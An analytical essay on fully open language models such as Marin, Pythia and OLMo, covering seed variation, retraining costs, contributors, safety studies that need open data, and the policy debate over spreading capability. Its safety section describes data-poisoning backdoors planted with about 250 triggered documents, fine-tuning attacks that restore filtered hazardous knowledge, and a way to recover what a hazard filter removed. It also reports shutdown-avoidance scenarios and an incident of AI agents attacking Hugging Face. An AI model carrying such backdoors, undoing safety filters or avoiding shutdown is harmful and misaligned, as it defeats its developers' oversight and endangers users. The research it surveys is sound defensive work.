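Most published conclusions about pretraining rest on one run per setting. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) measured how much that matters by training EleutherAI's five smallest Pythia models with nine extra seeds each. The team could keep the original data, code and settings because EleutherAI had published them. Including the five original models, there are 50 runs and about 7,000 checkpoints.

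Average accuracy varied little between seeds, except in the two 410-million-parameter runs with loss spikes. None of the 40 smaller models was an outlier, but two outliers are too few to show that larger models are less stable.

Individual answers varied much more. The team compared each model's multiple-choice answers with those of the original model of the same size, using Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{p - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

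where $p$ is the share of questions on which the two models agree and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. At the end of training, $\kappa$ was about 0.5. With four equally likely options, chance agreement is 25%, so a $\kappa$ of 0.5 means that the models give the same answer to 62.5% of the questions. They can have nearly the same score and still disagree on more than a third of the test.

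Two models trained on the same data may differ on the ferry problem just because their seeds differ. A researcher who wants to attribute such a difference to a document would have to repeat the comparison with several seeds or use many questions. Larger models may agree more often, and these were small enough to do no better than guessing on several of the benchmarks.

### The price of a complete retraining

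Retraining a whole Marin or OLMo model would test its published record more thoroughly than any of these studies, but it would also cost far more. Czech and colleagues assume an H100 costs $2 an hour. At that price, with the chip running at half its peak 16-bit speed, Marin 8B would take about 340,000 chip-hours, or $0.7 million. The 32B model would cost about $1.4 million, excluding the discarded cooldown. The 535B model would cost about $2.8 million, which is optimistic because mixtures of experts usually run less efficiently. By the same method, OpenLLaMA's 7-billion-parameter run would cost less than $50,000.

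Those prices cover one run with no mistakes. Paying them also wouldn't buy an exact rerun of the 8B or 32B model, because Marin trained both on TPUs and Levanter doesn't guarantee exact results on NVIDIA's chips.

Anyone retraining the model would also have to decide what to repeat. Marin improvised the phases of the 8B run and began it with the wrong position settings. Copying the mistakes would test whether the record is accurate. Someone who wanted a good model would probably benefit more from correcting them, but any difference in the result might then be due to the corrections.

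For most scientific questions, a few dozen small models are a better use of the money. But outsiders may not be able to study even those unless the people who trained them release the checkpoints. van der Wal and colleagues mention a group that trained ten 7-billion-parameter models with different seeds on 210 billion tokens each, but did not release the checkpoints. Anyone who wants to study variation between seeds at that size would have to spend about $100,000 to retrain them.

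### Who joins in

Open Athena also expects openness to bring in people. In announcing the 535B run, Open Athena argued that open science "enables the brightest minds everywhere to participate in this dialogue". Marin had invited contributions since May 2025, but the three outside researchers who worked on Snowball were the first to make substantial ones, by Feuer's account:

- Harshit Varma, of Berkeley, applied a fine-tuning method called Plateau Dropping, which made Snowball better at completing tasks in a computer's command line.
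- Marianna Nezhurina, of Jülich, taught the model to correct its own mistakes.
- Donghyun Lee, also of Berkeley, worked on the software for reinforcement learning and developed a version of Snowball that specialises in coding.

Three people in 17 months is a small number for a project that calls itself an open lab. All three worked on post-training, which outsiders can do without a supercomputer because it needs much less computing than pretraining. Some of this work could also have been done with an open-weight model, since anyone can fine-tune downloaded weights, but Lee's work on Marin's own training software could not.

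Outsiders have also helped in smaller ways. During the 32B run, Luca Soldaini of the Allen Institute suggested one of the safeguards the team tried against loss spikes. He could offer that advice while it was still useful because the run was public.

Other open projects have found it hard to turn volunteers into researchers. Scotti writes in *How to structure open science collaborations online* that the benefits of doing research on a public Discord server are often outweighed by the difficulty of managing people with different skills, backgrounds and time zones. Many of EleutherAI's volunteers arrived with no research experience and had no organised way to get started. EleutherAI responded with a summer programme that matched them to projects, and considered the first one quite successful even though it had no budget. Marin's speedrun and Datashop also give newcomers a defined task, but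 a short contest entry is a much smaller contribution than a change to the main model.

One could argue that contributions are the wrong thing to count, since most scientists who use a published dataset never add to it. The Allen Institute used RedPajama's text in Dolma without joining Together, and researchers used CRFM's GPT-2 copies to study neurons years after training finished. On this view, Marin succeeds if people read its records and reuse its code, even if nobody outside ever submits a change.

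This seems right for openness in general, and RedPajama and Pythia support it well. The evidence for Marin is thinner. Gonzalo Benegas, who works on a DNA model called MarinDNA, told Bushwick (2026) in *Meet Our Team* that his project uses many ideas from the main language model, and that working in the open lets the team share results without waiting for peer review. But Benegas works for Open Athena, so he could have borrowed those ideas even if Marin had been private. If a developer elsewhere avoided a mistake after reading the 32B retrospective, Marin's developers would probably never hear about it.

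## What safety research has gained from open data and training records

Much safety research needs only a model's weights. With a downloaded copy, researchers can try to get the model to give dangerous instructions, examine its internal activity, or train it further to see whether its safeguards hold. Publishing the data and training records as well helps safety research only if it allows studies that researchers could not do with the weights alone.

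| Study | What it needed | Would an open-weight model have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Planting a backdoor during fine-tuning | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Yes |
| Running safety benchmarks on Marin 8B | Weights | Yes |
| Adding text about well-behaved AI late in training | Base model weights and some of the original training text | Mostly |
| Planting a backdoor midway through pretraining | Data, code and a mid-run checkpoint with the optimizer's state | Only roughly |
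| Removing biology text, or text about AI, before pretraining | A public dataset, training code and enough computing for new models | No |
| Tracing an answer to its training text | All the training text | No |
| Proving which model another one came from | The order of the training text | No |

### Poisoning the training data

An attacker poisons a model by slipping malicious documents into its training text, often to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a trigger phrase. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that an attack's success depends on the number of malicious documents rather than their percentage of the training text. Researchers had assumed that the attacker must control a fixed percentage, which would make large models hard to poison because they train on so much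 text.

The team included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute. It trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained a snippet of ordinary text, the trigger and several hundred random tokens, so a model with the backdoor would write gibberish after the trigger. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%.

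Those runs required text and a lot of computing, but no one else's training records. Souly and colleagues used Pythia's records to test other conditions with less computing. EleutherAI had published the models' code, checkpoints and optimizer states, so the team could restart the 6.9-billion-parameter model from halfway through its training and poison only the next few hundred steps. This time the trigger made the model switch from English to German, and again the number of poisoned documents mattered much more than their share of the training data. The team could have continued training an open-weight model instead, but without the original data and optimizer state this would have imitated pretraining less closely.

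The weights of Llama 3.1 8B were enough for fine-tuning. The team trained the model to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger followed them. They repeated some of the experiments on GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's public interface, without access to the weights.

The gibberish backdoor is easy to measure but not very dangerous, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the German one. The result still matters to an open lab like Marin, because its Datashop accepts datasets from outsiders and a contributor could easily hide 250 documents in an upload. Anyone can search public data for a trigger phrase, but they would have to guess what it is.

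### Leaving out dangerous knowledge

Developers usually teach a finished model to refuse dangerous requests. Anyone with the weights can typically undo this in at most a few hundred steps of further training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, a collaboration between EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, tried removing dangerous knowledge from the training text instead.

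The team used biology as the test case. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on subjects related to biological weapons, and a program searched the training text for them. About 92% of the training documents contained too few of the terms to raise concern and were kept without further checks. The strict version of the filter removed all the rest. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents for the last stage of training, and those it judged harmless were kept, which cut the share removed at that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. The classifier used less than 1% as much compute as training the model.

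The team then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without the filter. Most of the text came from DCLM, the public web dataset that Marin 8B also started on.

The team measured what the models knew with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of fairly harmless facts that stand in for more dangerous ones. A model can score 46% on the standard version by always picking the longest of the four answers, when guessing should score 25%. The team therefore dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. On that harder version, the filtered models did no better than chance, and their general knowledge did not suffer.

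The study also compared filtering with the best safeguards researchers can add when they have only a model's weights. One of these, circuit breaking, retrains a finished model so that hazardous text scrambles its internal activity. It suppressed the knowledge about as well as filtering did, but further training quickly undid the suppression, even when the training text was ordinary Wikipedia articles. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the relevant biology, more than ten times what the post-training safeguards could withstand.

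This is strong evidence that filtering protects a model in a way that later training can't, but the protection has limits. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in its prompt. Circuit breaking helped with that, but no combination of defences resisted an attacker who both trained the model further and put such information in its prompt. The 10,000-step attack took only about 17 hours on two chips. O'Brien and colleagues think that good training data would be harder for an attacker to get than computing power, since WMDP cost over $200,000 to make. Filtering also doesn't stop somebody else from training a new model on the unfiltered text.

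### What models learn from text about AI

Filtering seems to work better for facts than for behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues point to other studies in which removing toxic text did not make models reliably safer. They suspect a model has to learn what bad behaviour looks like to avoid it.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the related idea that models learn how an AI is supposed to behave from what people write about AI. For example, Kyle O'Brien, who worked on both studies, pointed out in an online comment that future models will train on detailed accounts of the incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, unless developers filter those accounts out.

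Tice and colleagues trained four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter model. The first used ordinary text. For the second, they used a word list to remove documents about AI or about hostile non-human minds such as HAL 9000, 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two used ordinary text plus about 1% of synthetic documents, including news stories, papers and film plots, in which an AI faced a dangerous choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. They then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it, and counted how often it chose the misaligned one.

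| Base model | Scenarios covered by the synthetic documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The team asked every question with the options in both orders, so a model choosing at random would score 50%. The scores of 45% and 51% are both close to that. Adding bad examples had no effect on the other scenarios, and after post-training the model trained on them behaved better than the one trained on ordinary text. The main evidence that bad depictions of AI make models worse is the improvement from removing text about AI.

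The evidence that good depictions help is much stronger. The improvement carried over to scenarios that the synthetic documents didn't cover, though the same language model wrote both sets of questions and may have given them a common style. The improvement also persisted after post-training. When prompted to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained with good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the version trained on ordinary text. Training with the good examples lowered average benchmark scores by two to four points.

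To remove text about AI from the training data, the team needed open data and had to train a new model. Each training run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, or $40,000 at $2 an hour. The team saved most of the cost of one run by starting from the unfiltered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which made sense only because the team knew exactly what data that model was trained on.

When the team added good examples only in the last 1% of training, the post-trained model chose the misaligned action 15.2% of the time, compared with 13.2% when the examples ran through the whole of training. The late version used about a tenth as much synthetic text. This result partly supports a reader's guess, in the LessWrong discussion of *Alignment Pretraining*, that the content of the documents mattered more than when the model saw them. It also means that researchers could apply much the same method to an open-weight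 base model.

Half the text in that last 1% repeated earlier training data, which helps a model keep what it has already learned. This is the one part that researchers without open data would be missing. O'Brien writes that such text is difficult to match exactly when the developer hasn't published it, although it is safe to guess that the training data included most of Common Crawl. Researchers can still run a version of this kind of experiment without open data, but open data makes it cleaner.

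### Tracing an answer to its training text

If a model gives someone dangerous advice, or claims that a ferry carries 900 cars a week, searching the training text for the words may show where the output came from. Searching quickly is hard because the text contains trillions of tokens.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the Allen Institute that does this for the OLMo models. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the words that start there. All the copies of a phrase are then adjacent, so a program can find them by repeatedly halving the list, as a person would look up a name in a phone book. About 42 halvings narrow 4.6 trillion positions to one.

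For each answer, the system works as follows:

1. It finds the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data.
2. It keeps the most distinctive ones, which are usually long or contain rare words.
3. It fetches up to ten documents for each and ranks them by how closely they match the question and answer as a whole.

The search takes 4.5 seconds for a typical answer of about 450 tokens. In one example, OLMo correctly solved a math competition problem, and the system found one line of its solution, which calculated the number of ways to choose 4 things from 10, in the post-training data.

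Researchers can't match a model's answers to its training documents with open weights alone. But a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues stress. The equation 14 × 9 = 126 probably appears in many documents, and the model might have got it right without any of them. To show cause, researchers would have to retrain the model without those documents, as Tice and colleagues did with text about AI.

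*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. Every new name breaks a long match into short pieces that also appear in many unrelated programs. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace was much worse than a rival method at ranking the true source near the top.

### Proving where a model came from

In *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a way for developers to use the order of their training data to prove that a model is theirs, even if someone has trained it a little further and used it to run a scam or a network of fake accounts. The researchers, including co-author Percy Liang, all work at Stanford.

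The method uses the fact that a model remembers recent training text slightly better than older text. The developer takes a sample of training passages and asks the suspect model how probable it finds each one. Some passages are easy for any model to predict, so she divides by the probability from an unrelated model. She then computes

$$\phi = \rho\!\left(\log\frac{p_{\text{suspect}}(x_i)}{p_{\text{unrelated}}(x_i)},\; t_i\right),$$

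where $t_i$ is the point in training when passage $x_i$ came up. The function $\rho$ is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the two orderings match exactly and averages 0 if they have nothing to do with each other.

For example, suppose the original model read four passages in the order A, B, C, D, and ranking them by the suspect model's ratios, from lowest to highest, gives A, B, D, C. The correlation is 0.8, but one in six random orderings would give a correlation at least that high. Real tests use up to a million passages. Their correlations are between about 0.001 and 0.1, but a correlation of 0.01 over a million passages is ten standard errors from zero.

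The team tried this on more than 40 models that others had fine-tuned from Pythia and OLMo. For all but six, an unrelated model would have had at most about a one in 100 million chance of producing such a strong correlation. Three of the models that were hardest to trace had lost much of their ability to predict ordinary text, so their fine-tuning had obscured their origin by damaging them.

The test is harder if the developer can see only the suspect's writing. One method needs several hundred thousand tokens of it. Another needs only a few hundred, but the developer must first repeat the last part of her own model's training several times, with the data in a different order each time.

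The test's guarantee against false accusations depends on the training data being shuffled randomly. With a shuffle like the one Marin discarded after its first 32B cooldown, late passages might come mostly from one part of the collection. An unrelated model could predict those passages better for other reasons, and the test would wrongly link the two models.

A developer with secret data could run the test privately, but nobody else could check the result. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that the developer could publish the order of only part of the data, such as the Wikipedia articles.

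The test also exposed an error in EleutherAI's documentation, which describes a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model as trained on a version of the Pile without duplicates. The data order reflected in the model instead matches the version with duplicates, and a match this close would occur by chance with a probability of about $10^{-60}$. Neither the weights alone nor the documentation would have revealed the mistake. Researchers often use this model to study how training works, and any comparison that relied on the label needs rechecking.

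### What audits of datasets have found

Public data lets outsiders look for material that should not be in it. In the best-known case, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in December 2023 that LAION-5B, a public list of billions of web images with captions, included links to child sexual abuse images. Developers had used the list to train image generators. LAION, the non-profit behind it, took it down, and in August 2024 published a new version without the links that child-protection groups had helped it identify. As with Books3, the withdrawal didn't affect copies that people had already downloaded, or the models they had trained.

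In 2023, Abeba Birhane and colleagues also audited LAION's data for hateful content. O'Brien and colleagues cite these audits as evidence that modern training datasets contain abusive material.

Nobody could have made Thiel's discovery by examining an image generator's weights. Private datasets drawn from the same web may contain similar material, but only their owners can check, so the discovery doesn't show that open datasets are worse. James Landay of Stanford HAI similarly argues that without a model's training data, outsiders can't audit how fairly it represents different groups of people.

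Better search tools make audits easier, but Liu and colleagues warn that OLMoTrace could also make personal information, copyrighted text and toxic material in the training data easier to find. Some datasets, like RedPajama, were never analysed for personal information by the team that made them. An audit would be useful because they may contain such information, but a search engine might be harmful because it could expose it.

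### Few safety studies have used Marin

Marin has so far contributed little to this research directly. Kuditipudi and colleagues used Pythia and OLMo, although one of the researchers leads Marin. O'Brien and colleagues copied Pythia's architecture, and Tice and colleagues followed OLMo 3's post-training recipe.

*Apertus* (2025), a report on another family of fully open models, includes Marin 8B Instruct in its tests for bias, toxicity and resistance to harmful requests, which need only the model's weights. Marin did no safety tuning or evaluation on its 32B model, whose card advises caution and says the model is not meant to act fully autonomously. Marin's listed experiments cover topics such as scaling, 8-bit training and data-quality filters.

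Safety researchers have good reasons to prefer other models to Marin 8B and 32B. Pythia has many more checkpoints than Marin 8B, and Marin changed how it trained both models partway through, which makes it hard to connect a behaviour with a cause. The Delphi models should suit safety research better because they cover a range of sizes with a single recipe.

Marin may have more influence through its reports than through its models. O'Brien tells other safety researchers that, since they can't read everything, they should concentrate on the few papers that describe how someone built a model, and he lists Marin's among the "especially interesting" ones. He has been surprised how often safety researchers leave out the repeated training text that keeps a model coherent, a technique that model builders know well.

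### Whether the results hold for frontier models

All the models in these studies are far behind the best ones. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until they reached 50% on the standard version of WMDP-Bio. Tice and colleagues compare theirs to Llama 2, which dates from 2023. Even Snowball is about a year behind the best open-weight models of its size.

The behaviour that worries safety researchers most, such as deceiving an evaluator or sabotaging a project, usually takes long reasoning and tool use. Tice and colleagues acknowledge that their models can't do this. They also left out the reinforcement learning that frontier developers now rely on. Manifund's *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a grant proposal, cites research suggesting that effects like theirs depend on timing and can fade in later training. Tice and colleagues' method also did not prevent emergent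 misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow set of harmful examples behaves badly in general.

Laboratories can also run these experiments on their own models. Anthropic has scored the documents in a pretraining dataset for harmfulness and removed those above a threshold, without a significant loss on tests of general knowledge, code or prose. AE Studio worked with Anthropic's researchers on another way to keep dangerous knowledge out of released weights. The company says in a press release that its method also resisted simulated attackers who tried to train the knowledge back in.

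The most direct evidence on whether Tice and colleagues' result transfers also comes from a laboratory. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* extends their experiment to larger models and much heavier post-training. The effect persisted in multiple-choice and chat tests but did not carry over consistently to tests in which the model acted as an agent. This favours the sceptics, because the effect was least reliable in the setting that matters most, and experiments on a small open model could not have revealed that.

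Defenders of openness reply that outsiders can't check what a laboratory reports about its own models. Some developers say they filter their training data for safety, but none describes how, according to EleutherAI's blog post about the study, *Deep Ignorance*. Outside researchers can attack the study's filtered and unfiltered models and compare them, but they need a company's permission to train its closed model on hazardous text and see whether the filtered knowledge comes back.

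Outsiders can make the checks this reply describes, but there is less evidence that they do. The team behind the most substantial reuse of the *Deep Ignorance* models included the paper's lead author. The mislabelled Pythia model is a better example of outside checking, because the people who caught the error had not built the model.

So far, outsiders have tried ideas on small models they can take apart, and laboratories have found out whether those ideas work at scale. A large, fully open model would let outsiders test some ideas at scale themselves. The last-minute version of Tice and colleagues' experiment used only a billion tokens. Training Marin's 535B base model on that many tokens would take about $1.4 \times 10^{20}$ FLOP by the usual estimate, or a few hundred dollars of H100 time. Researchers would need roughly 100 H100s just to hold the model in memory during training. The original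 data for the repeated half would be public. But to test the model as an agent, researchers would also have to post-train it, and they would face the same shortage of public reinforcement-learning data that held back Snowball.

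## How far full openness spreads capability

Everything that would let a safety researcher experiment on Marin's 535B model is also available to people who want to misuse it, and to companies and governments that want to train a stronger one. Many capable models were already free to download, so how much further Marin spreads capability depends on what its published data, methods and failures add. Each artefact helps different people and leaves them with a different obstacle.

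| Artefact | Who gains most | What they can do | What still limits them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Anyone who can rent a server | Use the model at once, fine-tune it, or generate training text with it | Very little |
| Data and the code that processed it | Developers training their own models, and anyone trying to undo a data filter | Retrain with changes, or find the text that a filter removed | Compute, unless they only fine-tune |
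| Efficiency methods | Everyone who trains models, including closed laboratories and states | Get a better model from the same chips | The number of chips, and the skill to use them |
| Failure records | Teams new to large runs | Skip experiments that would have failed | Compute for the run itself |

### What Marin's weights add

Running a model takes far less hardware than training one. At one byte per parameter, the 535B model would take up 535 gigabytes and fit on a single server with eight H100s. At $2 an hour per chip, that server costs $16 an hour. Compute therefore hardly limits the use of Marin's weights, and their marginal risk depends on whether they offer anything that other downloadable models don't.

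Fully open models have so far done very little to spread capability. Snowball, Marin's post-trained model, performs about as well as OpenAI's GPT-OSS by the project's own measure. The larger version of GPT-OSS scored 24 on the testing company Artificial Analysis's benchmark index in July 2026. Inkling, an open-weight model from the American start-up Thinking Machines, scored 41, according to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI CTO Murati's Thinking Machines drops Inkling*.

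Stronger models followed. In October Meta released Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters, 42 billion of them active. In *Open-source AI without Jensen* and other recent posts, Lambert (2026) ranks it behind two Chinese models from the summer, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He considers all Western open-weight models far behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has about three trillion parameters. Its developer, Moonshot AI, promised to release the weights by 4 November.

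Some of these models are good enough at hacking to worry people. Lambert thinks GLM-5.3 has reached the level that caused alarm when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos in April. Staff at the research institute Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could steal files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox. Lambert argued in the autumn that even releasing Mythos's weights would have been "more or less fine". He has become less sure since a wave of serious software vulnerabilities in October, though he knew of no major hack using a popular Chinese open-weight model.

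The 535B model will be more capable than Snowball, but it is a base model, so anyone who wants it to write exploits or run a long task has to post-train it first. Marin hasn't trained it to refuse dangerous requests, but that matters less because companies already sell access to open-weight models with their refusals removed. Lambert's podcast notes link to two of these companies.

Weights can also help other developers train new models. Thinking Machines used an earlier Kimi model to generate some of Inkling's training text. Marin's licence allows this, while Muse Spark Open's custom licence places conditions on the model's output. But GLM-5.2 also has a permissive licence, and National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* reports that US government evaluators judged it "probably the most capable open-weight AI model" when it came out in June. Marin's weights therefore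 probably add almost nothing to other developers' ability to train new models, at least while Chinese models such as GLM-5.2 remain available.

### Undoing a data filter

Public data could be more dangerous than public weights if Marin adopted a filter for hazardous biology like the one in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues expected that anyone trying to undo the filtering would struggle mainly to find good training data. But they published the filter's code, and most of their source text was already public, so anyone can run the filter over that text and keep the documents it removes.

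Keeping the code secret wouldn't solve this. If a developer publishes the filtered dataset, an attacker can compare it with the public collection it came from and list the missing documents.

The strict filter removed about 8% of the documents. If they were of average length, they contain on the order of 40 billion tokens, more than a hundred times as many as the strongest attack the team tried. Training the team's 6.9-billion-parameter model on all the removed text would take about $1.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, or less than $2,000 of H100 time if the chips ran at half their peak speed. Nobody seems to have tested whether this training would restore the missing knowledge. Most of the removed text is harmless, so it might work less well per token than a dataset compiled for the purpose.

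A fully open developer could reduce the problem by mixing the hazard filter with many ordinary quality filters, so that the missing documents were mostly spam and duplicates. It could also decline to publish the list of what it removed and why, which would make it less open. For now, an attacker would have no reason to search for the removed documents, because he could download an unfiltered model instead.

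### The compute barrier

For everything except using and fine-tuning a finished model, the main obstacle is compute. By the usual estimate, the 535B run took

$$6 \times (23 \times 10^{9}) \times (18 \times 10^{12}) \approx 2.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}.$$

The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ FLOP, and requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. California's law on frontier models applies to models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about $5 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP to train Grok 4, which came out in July 2025.

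| Run or threshold | FLOP | Compared with Marin 535B |
|---|---|---|
| Marin 535B | $2.5 \times 10^{24}$ | 1 |
| EU threshold | $10^{25}$ | 4 times |
| Inkling (41 billion active parameters, 45 trillion tokens) | $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ | 4.5 times |
| California threshold | $10^{26}$ | 40 times |
| Grok 4, Epoch AI's estimate | $5 \times 10^{26}$ | 200 times |

Even with a perfect copy of Marin's recipe, a developer would need many more chips to get near the frontier. But the recipe would let a start-up, a group of universities or almost any government carry out a mid-sized training run, because the chips for a clean run might cost only about $3 million at $2 per chip-hour.

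The US government is trying to keep this barrier high for China. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes a rule, in force since 19 November, that requires exporters to have a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres abroad that rent more than a fixed amount of computing power to a Chinese company. The limit is about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation repeated in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

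At half their peak speed, 750 H100s would take about 77 days to do as much arithmetic as the 535B run, and 43 years to do as much as Grok 4's. The 77-day figure is optimistic for a mixture of experts, and Chinese companies also have chips in China. But the limit would still be a serious obstacle to a frontier run and only a minor one to a run like Marin's.

Because compute is so unequal, the same method benefits some developers far more than others. A 10% improvement in efficiency saves $2.5 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP on Marin's largest run and $5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP on a run the size of Grok 4's, which is as much compute as 20 of Marin's largest runs. The largest laboratories would gain the most from a new method unless they already had it, in which case the main beneficiaries would be developers with plenty of chips and less experience, such as a new company or a state programme.

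Failure records help the same developers. Avoiding a repeat of Marin's discarded 32B cooldown would save roughly $220,000 at the same prices. That is a small saving, but inexperienced people can also learn from the records what a failing run looks like, and experienced people are scarce. Lambert quotes Dylan Patel, the chief executive of the research firm SemiAnalysis, on why American companies haven't simply paid for a better open model: "It's not money, it's talent, man." If he's right, logs and retrospectives may spread capability more than the money they save suggests.

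### The case against publishing methods

Releasing weights makes one model available, whereas publishing a training method makes every later model cheaper for anyone who adopts it. Critics' objections start from the fact that publication can't be undone. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, notes that developers lose control of weights once they publish them. Methods are even harder to contain, because a reader can use one in a model with no visible connection to its source.

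Permanence only matters if publication changes who has the knowledge, or when they get it. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe examined this in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). Computer security researchers often publish the software flaws they find, since attackers may know about them already and the vendor can issue a patch. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers can't assume publication will favour defenders in their field too. It depends on several things:

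- whether attackers would have obtained the knowledge anyway;
- whether they are able to understand and apply it;
- how much effort defenders will put into finding a solution;
- whether an effective solution exists, and how easily it can spread.

By this standard, some of Marin's records are much safer to publish than others. The report about GSM8K questions in a stored file is like a bug report, because other developers can use it to check their own files and an attacker learns nothing useful. No fix can counter a more efficient training recipe, so the safety of publishing one depends almost entirely on whether people who would misuse it already know it or lack the chips to use it.

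Another part of the objection is that more efficient training weakens rules based on operation counts. Suppose a dense model needs $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to reach a certain loss, three times the EU's threshold. Marin estimates that its mixture-of-experts recipe needs 6.7 times less arithmetic than its dense one. The same loss would then take $4.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, or $7.9 \times 10^{24}$ if the real factor were only 3.8, and both figures are below the threshold. The European Commission can change the threshold or designate a model below it because of the model's capabilities, but only after noticing the problem.

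This effect is real, but Marin is responsible for only a small part of it, because other developers had been training mixtures of experts for years. Dial chose an architecture for the 535B model that resembled those in the literature so that Marin could use what others had learned about reinforcement learning. The part of the gain that was new to the rest of the world must be much smaller, and nobody has measured it.

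Finally, critics argue that public recipes make a slowdown harder to coordinate. If only a few laboratories know how to train the best models, an agreement among them covers most of the people who could break it, but once the recipes are public, it has to cover everyone with enough chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction unless governments stop its development, takes this argument furthest. Its researchers drafted a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025).

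MIRI's draft would ban training runs above $10^{24}$ FLOP and require monitoring of those above $10^{22}$. It would also restrict research on better AI algorithms, because each improvement lets a smaller, more easily hidden cluster train a model as dangerous as those the cap is meant to prevent. The 535B run would be about two and a half times the cap. The draft would probably also restrict Marin's research on optimizers and scaling.

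MIRI's reasoning seems sound if you accept that a treaty is needed, but it is much less clear what Marin should do without one. Other groups had published QK-Norm, Muon and mixtures of experts before Marin used them. Chinese companies have made public their architectures as well as their weights, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). A slowdown would be hardly any easier to arrange if Marin stopped publishing.

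But the same argument applies to every open project, and together these projects have greatly advanced public knowledge. Anyone who judges each release by its marginal risk will approve nearly all of them, even if their combined effect is harmful. The case against open methods therefore mainly supports a shared rule, and it gives a single small laboratory only a weak reason to stop on its own.

In the United States, such a rule would also raise constitutional problems. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, but argues that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections anyway. Papers and source code look much more like ordinary speech than a file of numbers does, so restrictions on publishing methods would probably be harder to defend than restrictions on releasing weights.

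### Concentration of power and outside scrutiny

Supporters of openness worry more about a few companies controlling the technology. James Landay, in a Stanford HAI article on the institute's standard for openness, objects that those companies decide who gets access, at what price, and whose values the models reflect. A government can also restrict access through these companies. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic an unpublished letter requiring export licences before any foreign person could use its two newest models. National Law Review reports that most of the world lost access to one of them for almost three weeks, and that access to the other was still restricted to approved US institutions in July.

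Downloadable weights are enough to guard against that kind of cut-off, but users still depend on the developer for the next model. Landay warns that downloads alone would replace "one set of closed labs for another". Publishing data and methods lets someone else build the next model. The best argument for publishing more than weights is that more people would be able to train capable models, which is also the basis of the case against it.

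Full openness may not spread much power. Artzi (2026) points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that volunteers can write open-source software because they mainly contribute their own time, while training a model also takes expensive hardware and energy. Marin's largest run, for example, depended on one foundation's money. Publishing Marin's recipe gives more independence to organisations that can raise a few million dollars, but almost none to individuals.

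Artzi, a computer scientist at Cornell who also works for Google DeepMind, speaks openly about everyone's motives, including those of academics, for whom open models are a "lifeline". Open models threaten the valuations of OpenAI and Anthropic, and they suit NVIDIA's business. Microsoft (2026) published an open letter in which technology companies present open weights as a source of American competitiveness. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they help explain why companies have said much more about weights than about training data, which few of them want to release.

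The argument from scrutiny is stronger now that official scrutiny is less visible. *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that the US government's AI testing centre has no permanent leader, receives $10 million a year and has stopped publishing its research. Its British counterpart has about eight times as much money. When official testers don't publish, the public depends more on outside researchers, who can study only what they can access. Studying Marin's models can show whether a safety method works in principle, or how a certain kind of training data changes behaviour, but it reveals nothing directly about GPT-6 Astra or Claude.

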